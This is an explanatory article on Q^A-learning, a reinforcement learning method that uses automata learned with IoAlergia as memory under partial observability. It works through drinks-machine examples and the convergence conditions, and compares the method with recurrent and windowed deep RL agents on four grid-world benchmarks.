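# Bernhard Aichernig and coauthors on reinforcement learning under partial observability guided by learned models

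## Why partial observability calls for memory

Q^A-learning is a reinforcement learning method for agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. From its recorded experience, the agent learns a small probabilistic automaton, a machine with finitely many states and random transitions between them, and uses the automaton's current state as its memory. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2022) first described the method in *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models*, a preprint from June of that year. Edi Muškardin wrote the paper with Martin Tappler, Bernhard Aichernig and Ingo Pill at Graz University of Technology and the research centre Silicon Austria Labs. They presented it in November 2023 at iFM, a conference on formal methods in software engineering. Springer's proceedings are dated 2024, so the paper is also cited as Muškardin,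 Tappler and colleagues (2024). Chapter 7 of Muškardin (2024), *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Aichernig supervised, gives a fuller account that adds more rival methods and a section on limitations.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it chooses an action, the environment changes state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy that yields the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

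The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function δ that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state. An agent that knows the current state therefore gains nothing from remembering the past, so some optimal policy is memoryless.

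Tabular Q-learning exploits this. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, and the entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward to come if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. When an action a leads from s to s′ and brings reward r, the agent revises one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

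The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate. Muškardin's experiments use γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, so each new experience moves the entry a tenth of the way towards the new estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry in the current state's row, but with a small probability ε it picks at random to keep exploring. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge to the optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The agent must know which state it is in, but it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

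### The drinks machine

Under partial observability, the agent lacks that knowledge. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, gives the example of a robot that sees only what is in front of it and must decide whether to back up. The right choice depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, but the camera image is the same either way. The formal model is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP with a finite set of observations and a function that assigns one observation to each state. The agent sees only the observation, and several states may share the same one.

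Muškardin and colleagues use a hot-drink vending machine with five states to illustrate the problem. Inserting a coin in the idle state leads to one of two hidden states, here called coffee-ready and tea-ready, and the machine beeps in both. Pressing the button then delivers the corresponding drink. Inserting another coin produces another beep and may change the hidden state.

Suppose the first coin leads to tea-ready with probability 0.1, and every further coin leads to either hidden state with probability 0.5, regardless of the current state. After two coins, the chance of tea is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and further coins don't change it. An agent earns a reward of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and the episode ends when it gets a drink. At the first beep, pressing the button is worth 0.1, while inserting a second coin and then pressing the button is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, where 0.9 is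 the discount factor. At the second beep, another coin would only delay the reward. The best plan is therefore coin, coin, button, which requires the agent to act differently after the same beep.

Q-learning with one row for "beep" cannot find this plan. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed that if the agent explores with a fixed random policy, each entry converges to an average over the hidden states behind the observation, weighted by how often the exploring agent is in each. Suppose the agent picks coin or button with equal chance at every beep. Half of its button presses come at the first beep and half at later ones, so the entry for the button settles at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, although the correct value is 0.1 at the first beep and 0.5 at later ones. A coin leads from "beep" back to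 "beep", so its entry settles at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The trained agent therefore presses the button at the first beep and gets tea one time in ten.

| Row in the table | Coin | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Beep (one row for all beeps) | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| First beep | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Any later beep | 0.45 | 0.50 |

More training or a different mix of exploration would not help. In the shared row, the coin's value is always 0.9 times the button's, so the coin ranks lower. With two rows instead of one, the same update rule finds the best plan.

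### Beliefs

For this machine it is enough to count coins. The general remedy is to keep track of a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states the environment may be in, given the trace so far. (A trace is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one episode.) When the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes z, its new belief in each state s′ that produces observation z is

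b′(s′) = [ Σ b(s) · δ(s, a, s′) ] / P(b, a, z)

where the sum runs over all states s, and P(b, a, z) is the total probability of observing z after action a under belief b. States that do not produce z get probability zero. In the drinks machine the first beep gives a belief of 0.9 in coffee-ready and 0.1 in tea-ready, and the second coin turns it into 0.5 and 0.5 by the sum worked out above. The denominator is 1 in this case, since a coin always produces a beep.

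*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, gives an example with a more informative observation. An agent moves left or right along a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and can see only whether it is at the goal, cell 2. On leaving the goal, it lands in one of the other three cells with probability 1/3 each. If it then moves right and does not see the goal, it cannot have started in cell 1. It either started in cell 0 and is now in cell 1, or started in cell 3 and bumped into the wall. Each case had probability 1/3, and dividing by their total, 2/3, gives a new belief of 1/2 for each. If the agent moves right again and still does not see the goal, it must be in cell 3.

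Beliefs can serve as the states of an MDP, called the belief MDP. From belief b, action a leads to the updated belief b′ with the probability of the observation that produces b′. Every possible trace leads to exactly one belief, so the belief MDP is an instance of what Muškardin and colleagues call a deterministic labelled MDP. Cassandra and colleagues explain that it is also Markovian, since earlier beliefs add nothing useful to the current one, and that an optimal policy for the belief MDP is optimal for the original POMDP. The agent can therefore use a memoryless policy again, choosing actions from the belief instead of the state. For the drinks machine with a tea chance of 0.1 and then 0.5, the belief MDP has five states: idle, first beep, later beep, coffee and tea.

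Small changes to the probabilities can make the number of possible beliefs infinite. Suppose the first coin makes the machine tea-ready with probability 0.2. Each further coin keeps a tea-ready machine tea-ready with probability 0.2 and never makes a coffee-ready machine tea-ready. The chance of tea is then 0.2 after one coin, 0.04 after two, 0.008 after three, and 0.2ⁿ after n. These values are all different, so each beep gives the agent a belief it has never held before. This five-state POMDP therefore has a belief MDP with infinitely many states, and no table can have a row for each.

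Recording only which hidden states are possible, without their probabilities, does not help. Muškardin points out that an estimator that does this produces the same estimate after one, two or three coins, namely that the machine is coffee-ready or tea-ready.

However, an agent may not need unlimited memory even when the belief MDP is infinite. On this second setting of the machine, an agent that wants tea should press the button at the first beep and needs no memory. One that wants coffee, with γ = 0.9, can expect 0.8 by pressing at once, 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864 after one more coin, and about 0.804 after two more, so it only has to tell the first beep from the second. Cassandra and colleagues observed something similar on larger examples when they compressed computed policies into graphs whose nodes specify the next action. Thirty nodes were enough for most of the problems they tried, although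 the space of beliefs is continuous. A small automaton is therefore a plausible form of memory.

### The argument over state estimation

The belief update requires the agent to know δ. Cassandra and colleagues assume a complete model of the environment from the outset, but a reinforcement learner has no such model. In Q^A-learning, it starts out knowing only which actions exist, so it must learn a model of the hidden states before it can track them.

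Researchers tried this in the early 1990s. Chrisman had the agent learn a probabilistic model from experience alongside its policy, and use the model to track the parts of the world it could not currently see. McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, used a hidden Markov model, a probabilistic automaton whose states can be observed only through their outputs, and split a state in two only when the split helped the agent predict future reward. The agent would thus build only as much memory as its task required, rather than a model of everything it could perceive. Muškardin and colleagues place their work in this tradition.

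Singh and colleagues objected to state estimation altogether. They argued that it always relies on strong assumptions about the environment, usually including a known number of states. It also takes a lot of computation, they said, and may need a great deal of data. It can turn a finite problem into a search through a continuous space of estimates, and anything the agent learns about control is wasted until the estimator becomes accurate. They proposed using an agent without memory that chooses its actions at random, with well-chosen probabilities for each observation.

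Random choice helps somewhat on the first setting of the drinks machine. An agent that presses the button at a random 28% of beeps, which is about the best rate for γ = 0.9, can expect a discounted reward of 0.29 from the first beep on. The best fixed response to a beep yields 0.10, and the plan that tells the beeps apart yields 0.45. Singh and colleagues acknowledged this gap and gave an example in which two states look identical. In each state, one action earns a reward R and switches to the other state, while the other action loses R and changes nothing. The two actions swap roles between the states. An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. Random choice breaks even on average. An agent that alternates loses R at most once and earns R at every later step, and to alternate it only needs to remember its last action. Since R can be any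 size, the reward lost by confusing just two states has no upper limit.

McCallum argued for memory again in a later paper, *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, writing that a randomised policy degenerates into a random walk when many states look alike, and that occasionally choosing a wrong action may be too dangerous when that action does harm. However, *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable domains, though finding the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The value of memory therefore depends on the environment.

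Muškardin and colleagues repeat an old criticism of Chrisman's and McCallum's methods, that they assume a known number of states, and present Q^A-learning's freedom from this assumption as an advantage. The criticism fits the two older methods only loosely, since both add states by splitting existing ones as evidence comes in. McCallum himself criticized them for needing a very large number of training steps, which is also a concern for any new method that learns a model.

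An agent can also have memory without learning a model, by looking at a fixed window of recent observations or by carrying information forward in the numerical state of a recurrent neural network. Neither method explicitly identifies the hidden states. McCallum had already objected that a window is wasteful when too long and useless when too short, but windows and recurrent networks became the usual choice in deep reinforcement learning. Muškardin and colleagues test an explicit model against both.

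## How Q^A-learning builds memory from a learned model

The model in Q^A-learning comes from IoAlergia, an algorithm that turns recorded traces into a deterministic labelled MDP. This is passive automata learning, which means the algorithm works from the traces it is given, without querying the environment for particular new ones. That suits a reinforcement learner, which produces traces anyway. Carrasco and Oncina published the original algorithm, Alergia, in 1994 for systems that only produce outputs. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extended it to systems that respond to inputs. The same group's longer paper, *Learning Deterministic Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking* (2016), proves when the algorithm finds the right model. The group wanted models for checking whether a system meets its specification, whereas Muškardin and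 colleagues use them as memory.

### Merging histories into states

IoAlergia first arranges the traces in a prefix tree. The root stands for the start of every episode, and each node below it stands for one sequence of actions and observations, so two traces share a path until they first differ. A node's label is the last observation in its sequence. Each edge carries an action and the number of traces that passed along it.

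In the drinks machine's first setting, the chance of tea is 0.1 at the first beep and 0.5 at every later one. A coin leads from the root of the tree to a beep node. From there, the button leads to a coffee node or a tea node, and another coin leads to a second beep node. If the agent has pressed the button 100 times at each of the first three beeps, the tree might record 10 teas at the first, 50 at the second and 50 at the third.

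The tree reproduces the data exactly, but it makes poor memory because it grows with every new sequence and cannot predict anything about unrecorded ones. IoAlergia therefore merges nodes that seem to represent the same state. It colours nodes red when it accepts them as states of the final model, and colours their direct successors blue until it has decided what to do with them. At the start, only the root is red. The algorithm compares a blue node with the red nodes. If it finds a compatible red node, it redirects the blue node's incoming edge there and merges the blue node's subtree into the red node's, adding up the counts. Otherwise, it colours the blue node red. When no blue nodes remain, it divides the counts by their totals to get transition probabilities.

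Two nodes are compatible if they have the same label and if, for each action, the next observations occur with similar frequencies at both. The same must hold for all their descendants reached by the same actions and observations. In the example, the first beep node has a different label from the root, so it turns red. The second beep node has the same label as the first, but half of its button presses gave tea, compared with a tenth at the first, so it turns red too. The third beep node is compatible with the second and merges with it, which turns the coin edge at the second into a loop. The coffee nodes become one state and the tea nodes another. The resulting model has five states and is exactly the machine's belief MDP, although the algorithm had no information about the hidden states or their number.

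Mao and colleagues run every comparison on the counts in the original tree, even after merging. Pooled counts would contain more data, but the test assumes independent samples, and samples pooled because they passed a similarity test are no longer independent. This choice matters for the theory but made little difference in their experiments.

### How much data a distinction takes

The comparison of frequencies is a Hoeffding test, named after a bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. Suppose an action led to a certain observation f₁ times out of n₁ at one node and f₂ times out of n₂ at another. The test counts the two frequencies as different when

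|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| ≥ (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/ε))

Here ε sets how strict the test is. It is unrelated to the exploration rate, which is usually also written ε. A smaller ε raises the threshold, so more nodes merge and the model gets smaller. If either node has no samples for the action, the test treats the two nodes as alike.

All the Q^A-learning experiments use ε = 0.05, which makes the square root on the right about 1.36. With 100 button presses at each beep, the threshold is 0.2 × 1.36, or about 0.27. The difference between 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.4, well above the threshold.

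The second setting of the machine is harder. There the chance of tea is 0.2 at the first beep and falls to a fifth of its value with each further coin, so the belief MDP is infinite. Each gap is a fifth of the one before, and since the threshold shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, each new distinction takes 25 times as much data:

| Beeps to tell apart | Chances of tea | Button presses needed at each |
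|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.2 and 0.04 | about 290 |
| Second and third | 0.04 and 0.008 | about 7,200 |
| Third and fourth | 0.008 and 0.0016 | about 180,000 |

These figures assume that the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities. Data also gets scarcer with each coin. An agent that picks coin or button with equal chance at every beep ends a quarter of its episodes at the second beep and an eighth at the third. It would need about 42,000 episodes to separate the two, but most of the experiments stop at 30,000. IoAlergia thus truncates an infinite belief MDP to a finite model, and the cutoff depends on the amount of data.

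The cut may not hurt the agent's performance. To get coffee from this machine, an agent only has to tell the first beep from the second, which takes a few hundred presses at each. Muškardin and colleagues rely on such cases when they argue that an approximate model can carry enough information. But the algorithm cannot determine which distinctions the task requires. It finds the ones that show up clearly in the observations, and may take a long time to detect a rare event that greatly affects the reward.

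With little data, IoAlergia tends to merge too many states. In *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, von Berg and Aichernig (2025) tested it on a car alarm that sometimes fails to register a closing door. They gave it 200 random traces of 10 to 20 steps and left ε at 0.05, the default in AALpy, the software library Q^A-learning also uses. The learned model had one state too few. Mao and colleagues fixed ε at 0.5 in some of their experiments, a value that would reduce the 7,200 presses above to about 2,700. They found the results fairly robust to the choice of ε, with the best accuracy when the learned model was somewhat larger than the true one.

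### The extended state

During an episode, the agent follows its own trace through the model. In a deterministic labelled MDP, there is at most one next state for a given current state, action and new observation, so the agent can look up the next state without a belief update. It chooses its action based on the extended state, which consists of the current observation, the model's current state and a flag for whether the model still covers the trace.

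The flag is needed because the model contains only transitions that appeared in some trace. Suppose the first model of the drinks machine is learned from ten button presses at the first beep. If each press has a 0.1 chance of giving tea, there is about a one in three chance that none of them did, and the model then has no transition from the first beep to tea. When tea does appear, the flag changes to "undefined" and the model state stays at "first beep". Both stay that way until the episode ends, so in a longer task the agent cannot remember anything that happens afterwards and has only the current observation to add to the frozen state.

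Muškardin and colleagues expect such gaps to close where rewards are high. If high rewards follow an undefined transition, the Q-values of the actions leading there go up, the agent visits that part of the environment more often, and the next model has more data on it. Gaps that lead to low rewards can stay open without much harm. But the agent must first find the high rewards through random exploration, like any other Q-learner.

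### Training, replay and freezing

Training begins with a model learned from a few random traces. The agent then proceeds as in ordinary Q-learning, with one Q-table row for each extended state, and stores every trace with its rewards. Every 1,000 episodes, IoAlergia learns a new model from all the stored traces. The new model's states need not correspond to the old one's, so the agent cannot reuse the old Q-table. It starts a new table filled with zeros, then follows each stored trace through the new model and applies the usual update at every step, using the stored rewards.

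Replay works because the Q-learning update uses the best next action in the table, not the action the agent took next, so traces from early, poor policies are still useful. This partly answers Singh and colleagues' objection that early learning about control is wasted. Q^A-learning loses the early Q-values but keeps the experience they were learned from, and it can recompute the table without taking more steps in the environment.

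At a set point, usually after about 10,000 episodes, the agent freezes the model and continues with Q-learning alone. Aichernig and coauthors reason that a good enough model needs no replacement, and that a new one may even make the agent worse for a while. They chose the freezing point separately for each environment. The algorithm doesn't check whether the frozen model is good enough, but they mention comparing successive models as a possible way to automate the choice of when to freeze the model.

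IoAlergia receives the traces without their rewards. In the authors' description, the automaton captures the structure of the environment, while the Q-table keeps track of future reward. Leaving out rewards also keeps the model small, since situations that look the same but give different rewards would otherwise need separate states. McCallum's method, by contrast, split a state only if the split helped to predict reward.

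Leaving out rewards can deprive the agent of memory it needs, a problem that Muškardin and colleagues don't discuss. In Singh and colleagues' example of two identical-looking states, the agent should alternate between two actions, but the observation never changes. Without rewards, every node in the prefix tree has the same label and the same future, so IoAlergia merges the whole tree into a single state. The agent then has no memory, although remembering one action would be enough. Adding the reward to each observation would solve this, and Muškardin and colleagues suggest it as an extension for tasks whose rewards depend on past events. The problem doesn't arise on the drinks machine, because the reward depends only on the drink, which the agent sees.

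### What the extra state does to the Q-table

OfficeWorld, one of the test environments, shows the effect on a larger problem. It has four rooms with nine positions each. The agent starts in Room1 and has to reach a cookie in Room4 by moving up, down, left or right. In some positions it may slip and move in a different direction. It sees only the number of the room it is in. If it never slipped, it could go three steps left, three down, three right and one up, passing through all four rooms in order.

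These are some of the Q-values that the authors report, with and without the learned model (the flag is left out):

| Row in the table | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room1 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.45 | −0.39 |
| (Room1, s0) | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.75 | −0.39 |
| (Room1, s3) | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.06 | −0.35 |
| Room4 | 24.72 | 24.45 | 23.26 | 24.79 |
| (Room4, s10) | 97.3 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 93.8 |

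With the room number alone, one row of the table has to average over nine positions in Room1, so the four actions have nearly the same value, and left, the correct first move, has the lowest. With the model state added, left is clearly best in (Room1, s0), and up is best in (Room1, s3). Aichernig and coauthors write that every such pair has a clear best action. This slightly overstates the result, since in (Room2, s5) down leads left by only 1.23 to 1.07, but the contrast with the table that uses only room numbers is still clear.

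The extended table also contains rows that the agent never uses. All entries for (Room2, s0) are zero, because the agent is never in s0 while it observes Room2. As long as the model covers the trace, its state determines the observation, so the observation only adds information once the flag is "undefined".

### Probabilities or mere possibilities

Other researchers also give the agent a state estimate as an additional observation, but obtain it differently. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) track the belief support, the set of hidden states that are possible given the trace. This requires knowing in advance which transitions the environment can make, but not how likely each one is.

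On the second setting of the drinks machine, such an estimator cannot distinguish one beep from another. IoAlergia can distinguish the first beep from the second because the frequency of tea differs between them. The states of its model therefore reflect probabilities, although the agent receives only the name of a state.

Other tasks favour the belief support. Carr and colleagues sketch one in which the agent sees either orange or blue early on and has to choose between two actions at the end, depending on the colour. An estimator given the possible transitions distinguishes the two cases from the first episode. IoAlergia has to learn from data that the colour matters, and it can only do so at the end, by comparing nodes that the same actions and observations lead to. At ε = 0.05, it needs eight samples at each node even to distinguish an outcome that always happens from one that never does.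 If the agent picks among four actions at random, each extra step of delay leaves only a quarter as many episodes for any one sequence of actions, so a long delay can hide the distinction, at least until the agent settles into repeating certain sequences. Once the model has separate branches for orange and blue, it preserves the colour for as long as the episode stays within them. No window of fixed length can do this, which is probably the best argument for using an explicit model as memory.

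Belief supports also have an advantage for safety. Carr and colleagues use them to compute a shield, which blocks any action that could leave the agent unable to reach a goal while avoiding certain bad states. Whether a safe policy exists depends only on the support, so the guarantee holds whatever the probabilities are. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) still builds on the same kind of estimator. A model learned from traces does not provide this guarantee, because it lacks dangerous transitions that have not yet occurred.

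### The convergence guarantee and its conditions

Muškardin and colleagues argue that Q^A-learning finds an optimal policy in the limit of infinitely many episodes if the environment's belief MDP is finite. They claim no guarantee for infinite belief MDPs. Given enough traces, IoAlergia recovers a finite belief MDP, except that it merges states with identical futures. The learned model's current state then gives the agent everything useful about the past, so the extended state is Markovian and Watkins and Dayan's proof for Q-learning applies. The argument also needs differences in reward to be visible in the observations, as the two identical-looking states show.

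The step about IoAlergia rests on a theorem by Mao and colleagues, which requires the number of samples at every node of the tree to keep growing at least in proportion to the number of traces N. The agent must therefore never stop trying any action, though it may favour some over others, since the test compares frequencies for each action separately. The strictness ε must also shrink as data accumulates, because a growing tree means more comparisons, each with some chance of wrongly separating two copies of the same state. If ε stays fixed, such errors keep occurring. If ε = 1/Nʳ with r greater than 2, the learned structure is correct from some point on with probability 1. With r = 1, the probability that it is correct still tends to 1.

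The experiments meet neither condition. They keep ε at 0.05, reduce exploration steadily during training, and stop collecting data for the model when they freeze it. The fixed ε is the lesser problem, because wrongly splitting a state gives the agent two rows instead of one, which slows learning but hides no information. Following the theory would also require more data. With 10,000 traces and ε = 1/N, telling the second beep from the third would take about 19,300 presses at each, instead of 7,200. Mao and colleagues warn that very small values of ε can produce models that are too simple when data is limited.

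Freezing matters more because it makes any wrong merge permanent. After 10,000 episodes of evenly random exploration on the second setting of the drinks machine, the second and third beeps would still share a state. That is harmless for an agent that wants coffee. But in general, a frozen model that merges different beliefs gives the agent an extended state that isn't Markovian, so Watkins and Dayan's proof no longer applies. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) study Q-learning on such imperfect summaries of the past in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*. Standard Q-learning looks for a policy that always responds to the same summary in the same way, and they show with examples that a policy that also changes over time can do better.

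## How Q^A-learning compares with recurrent networks and stacked histories

A recurrent neural network can remember the past without a separate model of the environment. Its memory is a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the previous list and the latest observation. The network chooses each action from this hidden state. Training adjusts the memory and the choice of action together by tracing errors back through earlier steps. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare such a network to a state machine with infinitely many memory states.

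This design avoids two restrictions of Q^A-learning. A network accepts any numerical input, such as joint angles or a camera image, while IoAlergia needs a limited set of discrete observations. For continuous observations, Muškardin's thesis therefore recommends LSTMs, which are recurrent networks built to retain information over many steps. A recurrent network also uses rewards to learn what to remember, whereas IoAlergia never receives them. A recurrent agent that receives its last action as input could therefore learn to alternate actions in Singh and colleagues' example of two identical-looking states.

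Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) note in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* that making an ordinary agent recurrent takes only a few changed lines of code, and that the result applies to any POMDP. A stacked history, a fixed window of recent observations, is even simpler and works well when everything relevant happened recently.

### Four grid tasks

Muškardin and colleagues compared Q^A-learning with both kinds of memory in four small grid worlds. They gave the last five observations to three algorithms: DQN, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network; A2C, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward; and ACKTR, a variant of A2C that limits how far each update can change the policy. They also tested LSTM versions of A2C, ACKTR and ACER, a relative of A2C that reuses stored experience. All of these algorithms date from 2017 or earlier.

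Every agent had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The first task was OfficeWorld, the four-room grid in which the agent sees only its room number. In a variation, ConfusingOfficeWorld, diagonally opposite rooms share a number. The upper right and lower left rooms both appear as Room1, and the other two as Room2, so the same observation can require opposite moves.

In GravityDomain, gravity pulls the agent down with probability 0.5 in every state. A switch in the lower right corner turns gravity off and makes all moves reliable, so the best plan is to visit it before the goal. ThinMaze gives the agent the least information. Its only observations are "wall", when a wall blocks a move, and "cookie", at the goal.

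Agents trained for up to 30,000 episodes, or 50,000 in ThinMaze, but training stopped early if periodic tests were satisfactory. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal over 100 test episodes, with the number of training episodes in brackets. A dash means the agent found no policy that reached the goal within the step limit. The three rows for windows with actions come from Muškardin's thesis, where the window holds the last five observation-action pairs.

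| Agent | OfficeWorld | ConfusingOfficeWorld | GravityDomain | ThinMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 12 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Q^A-learning | 12 (3,000) | 18 (16,000) | 18 (3,000) | 32 (27,000) |
| DQN, window | 17 (2,000) | – | 75 (30,000) | – |
| A2C, window | 24 (12,000) | – | 75 (30,000) | – |
| ACKTR, window | 14 (2,000) | – | 75 (30,000) | – |
| DQN, window with actions | 19 (2,000) | 12 (3,000) | 75 (30,000) | – |
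| A2C, window with actions | – | – | 75 (30,000) | – |
| ACKTR, window with actions | 17 (4,000) | – | – | – |
| ACER, A2C and ACKTR, each with an LSTM | 12 (1,000) | – | 75 (30,000) | – |

Only Q^A-learning reached the goal reliably in all four tasks, but some tasks are more informative about memory than others.

OfficeWorld is a weak test of the differences between the agents, since nine of the ten solved it. Muškardin explains that each room has two actions that lead to the next room if the agent keeps repeating them. An agent can therefore get through by choosing between the two at random, much as Singh and colleagues proposed for agents without memory. The LSTM agents did best, needing a third as many episodes as Q^A-learning to reach the optimum.

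In GravityDomain, Q^A-learning found the optimal plan and none of the other methods did. Most of them learned to press "up" repeatedly, which reached the goal within the 100-step limit in only half of the test episodes. Their average was 75 steps, so if a failed episode counts as 100, the successful ones took about 50.

Pressing "up" every time requires no memory, so it is hard to say what went wrong. The agents may have been unable to keep track of the switch, or they may have settled for a policy that worked half the time because they rarely found the better one, which is rewarded only after a detour. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, tell such cases apart by training the same algorithm with more information about the state and seeing whether it does better. If the deep agents still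 pressed "up" when they could see their exact position and whether gravity was on, memory would not be the problem, but Muškardin's results include no such run.

ThinMaze looks like the strongest evidence for an explicit model, since every other method failed there. Q^A-learning found a route, but it was 60% longer than the shortest one. Muškardin attributes this to the large number of traces IoAlergia needs to approximate the maze's belief MDP. The stacked histories' failure is unsurprising, since a window of five steps covers only a quarter of the shortest route. An LSTM has no such cutoff, so this doesn't explain why it failed too.

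These figures come from the best of several training runs for each method, so they show what a method can achieve but not how often it does so. A method that solves a task in 20% of runs has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five runs, and would then look as good in the table as a method that never fails. Muškardin doesn't give the number of runs or how much their results varied. The dashes are therefore more informative than the small differences between figures, because a dash means that even the best run failed.

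### The missing actions

In ConfusingOfficeWorld, a task designed to make observations ambiguous, adding actions to DQN's short observation window changed the result. DQN with observation-action pairs reached the optimal 12 steps after 3,000 episodes, while Q^A-learning, which uses a learned automaton, needed 16,000 episodes and still took 18 steps.

This result appears in the thesis but not in the 2022 preprint. Muškardin and colleagues count six rival techniques in the abstract of their chapter in the iFM proceedings, which matches the preprint's three window agents and three LSTM agents.

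The layout of the rooms suggests why actions help. A successful agent moves left through the upper Room1 and right through the lower one, so if it can see its recent moves, it can tell which of the two rooms it is in. Each further move in the same direction keeps that information in its recent history.

More information also makes the input harder to learn from. Each observation is one of two room numbers, or a blank for steps before the episode began, so a window of five observations can take at most 3⁵ = 243 values, not counting the goal. Attaching one of four possible actions to each room number raises the limit to 9⁵ = 59,049. In ConfusingOfficeWorld, only DQN benefited from the larger input. In OfficeWorld, A2C went from a 24-step solution to none, and in GravityDomain, ACKTR stopped reaching the goal.

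Q^A-learning always uses the agent's past actions, because the automaton's transitions depend on them. Muškardin doesn't say whether the LSTM agents also received their past actions, and the thesis doesn't compare LSTM results with and without them. This uncertainty matters most in ThinMaze, where hitting a wall helps an agent work out its position only if it knows which way it tried to go.

An LSTM that doesn't receive its past actions as input can't reliably infer them during training. A2C, ACKTR and ACER sample each action from the policy's probabilities, so the hidden state may contain the probabilities but not the sampled action. If the LSTM agents lacked this input, their failure in ThinMaze is weak evidence about recurrent memory.

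Ni and colleagues list 18 earlier recurrent implementations, of which 14 received past actions and four received only observations. In three of their own five kinds of benchmark, the best configuration used observations alone. Past actions are therefore not always necessary, but they seem to be in ThinMaze.

### Training data and running time

Muškardin writes that LSTMs need substantially more data than automata learning to reach the same accuracy on discrete observations. In OfficeWorld, however, the only task in which both approaches found a good policy, all three LSTM agents needed 1,000 episodes, while Q^A-learning needed 3,000. The LSTM agents never reached a comparable policy in the other tasks, so the data requirements can't be compared there. The claim may be true of learning an accurate model of an environment, but these experiments measure how well an agent acts.

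Q^A-learning has a clearer advantage in computing time. Muškardin and colleagues compared running times only in OfficeWorld, because different training lengths would have skewed the comparison in the other tasks. On a laptop with a graphics card, Q^A-learning took about 3 seconds, the LSTM agents took 51 to 80 seconds, and the agents with a window of observations took 48 to 373 seconds. Updating a table takes much less computation than training a network, and learning the automaton adds little time. IoAlergia's running time grows with the cube of the sample size in the worst case, but in practice it has grown roughly in proportion to the sample size.

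Q^A-learning's advantage in running time depends on how quickly the environment responds, because it used 2,000 more episodes than the LSTM agents. If each episode took an extra 24 milliseconds, the fastest LSTM agent would finish at the same time as Q^A-learning, and at 39 milliseconds the slowest would too. Q^A-learning would therefore lose its lead on a physical robot, which responds more slowly than a simulated grid.

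The comparison also mixes differences in memory with differences in how the agents learn. Q^A-learning replays every stored trace whenever it learns a new model, whereas A2C and ACKTR learn only from recent experience, so part of Q^A-learning's success may come from replay. A comparison with an ordinary Q-table that has a row for each window of observation-action pairs would have isolated the automaton's contribution. In ConfusingOfficeWorld, such a table would have at most about 59,000 rows, which a laptop can easily hold.

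### Stronger recurrent agents

Ni and colleagues investigated why recurrent agents so often did badly as baselines. They tuned their own recurrent agent, using the same settings for all tasks within a benchmark, and compared it with six specialised methods in 21 environments. It matched or beat the specialised methods in 18.

Small design choices had large effects. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk without observing its velocities, switching from the learning algorithm TD3 to SAC raised the average return from 311 to 2,124. For a two-legged robot that saw only velocities, training on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 more than doubled the return. When the same robot saw only positions and angles, adding past rewards to the input raised the return from 982 to 1,345. Agents that used one recurrent network for both the policy and the value estimate failed on two simple tasks that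 agents with separate networks could learn.

Algorithms that learn from stored experience also generally did better than those that learn only from their current policy, such as A2C and ACKTR. Results from three older recurrent agents are therefore weak evidence about recurrent memory in general.

Most of these environments simulate robots with continuous observations, unlike the grid worlds. Two are more like the grid worlds, because the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions and its reward depends on the whole episode. In Delayed-Catch the reward comes late, and in Key-to-Door the agent must open a door at the end. The tuned agent, an LSTM that received whole episodes, solved both with about a hundredth of the specialised method's samples. Both tasks use images as observations, which IoAlergia could not handle directly. But an LSTM that can solve them might well do better in GravityDomain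 or ThinMaze than the LSTMs Muškardin and colleagues tried.

But high scores on such benchmarks don't always come from better memory. Tao and colleagues found that in robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities, recurrent agents often beat memoryless agents that could see the full state. Since the recurrent agents had less information, something else about the networks or their training must have helped. The number of neurons per layer and the number of copies of the environment running in parallel also made a difference. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend keeping such settings the same for every algorithm in a comparison.

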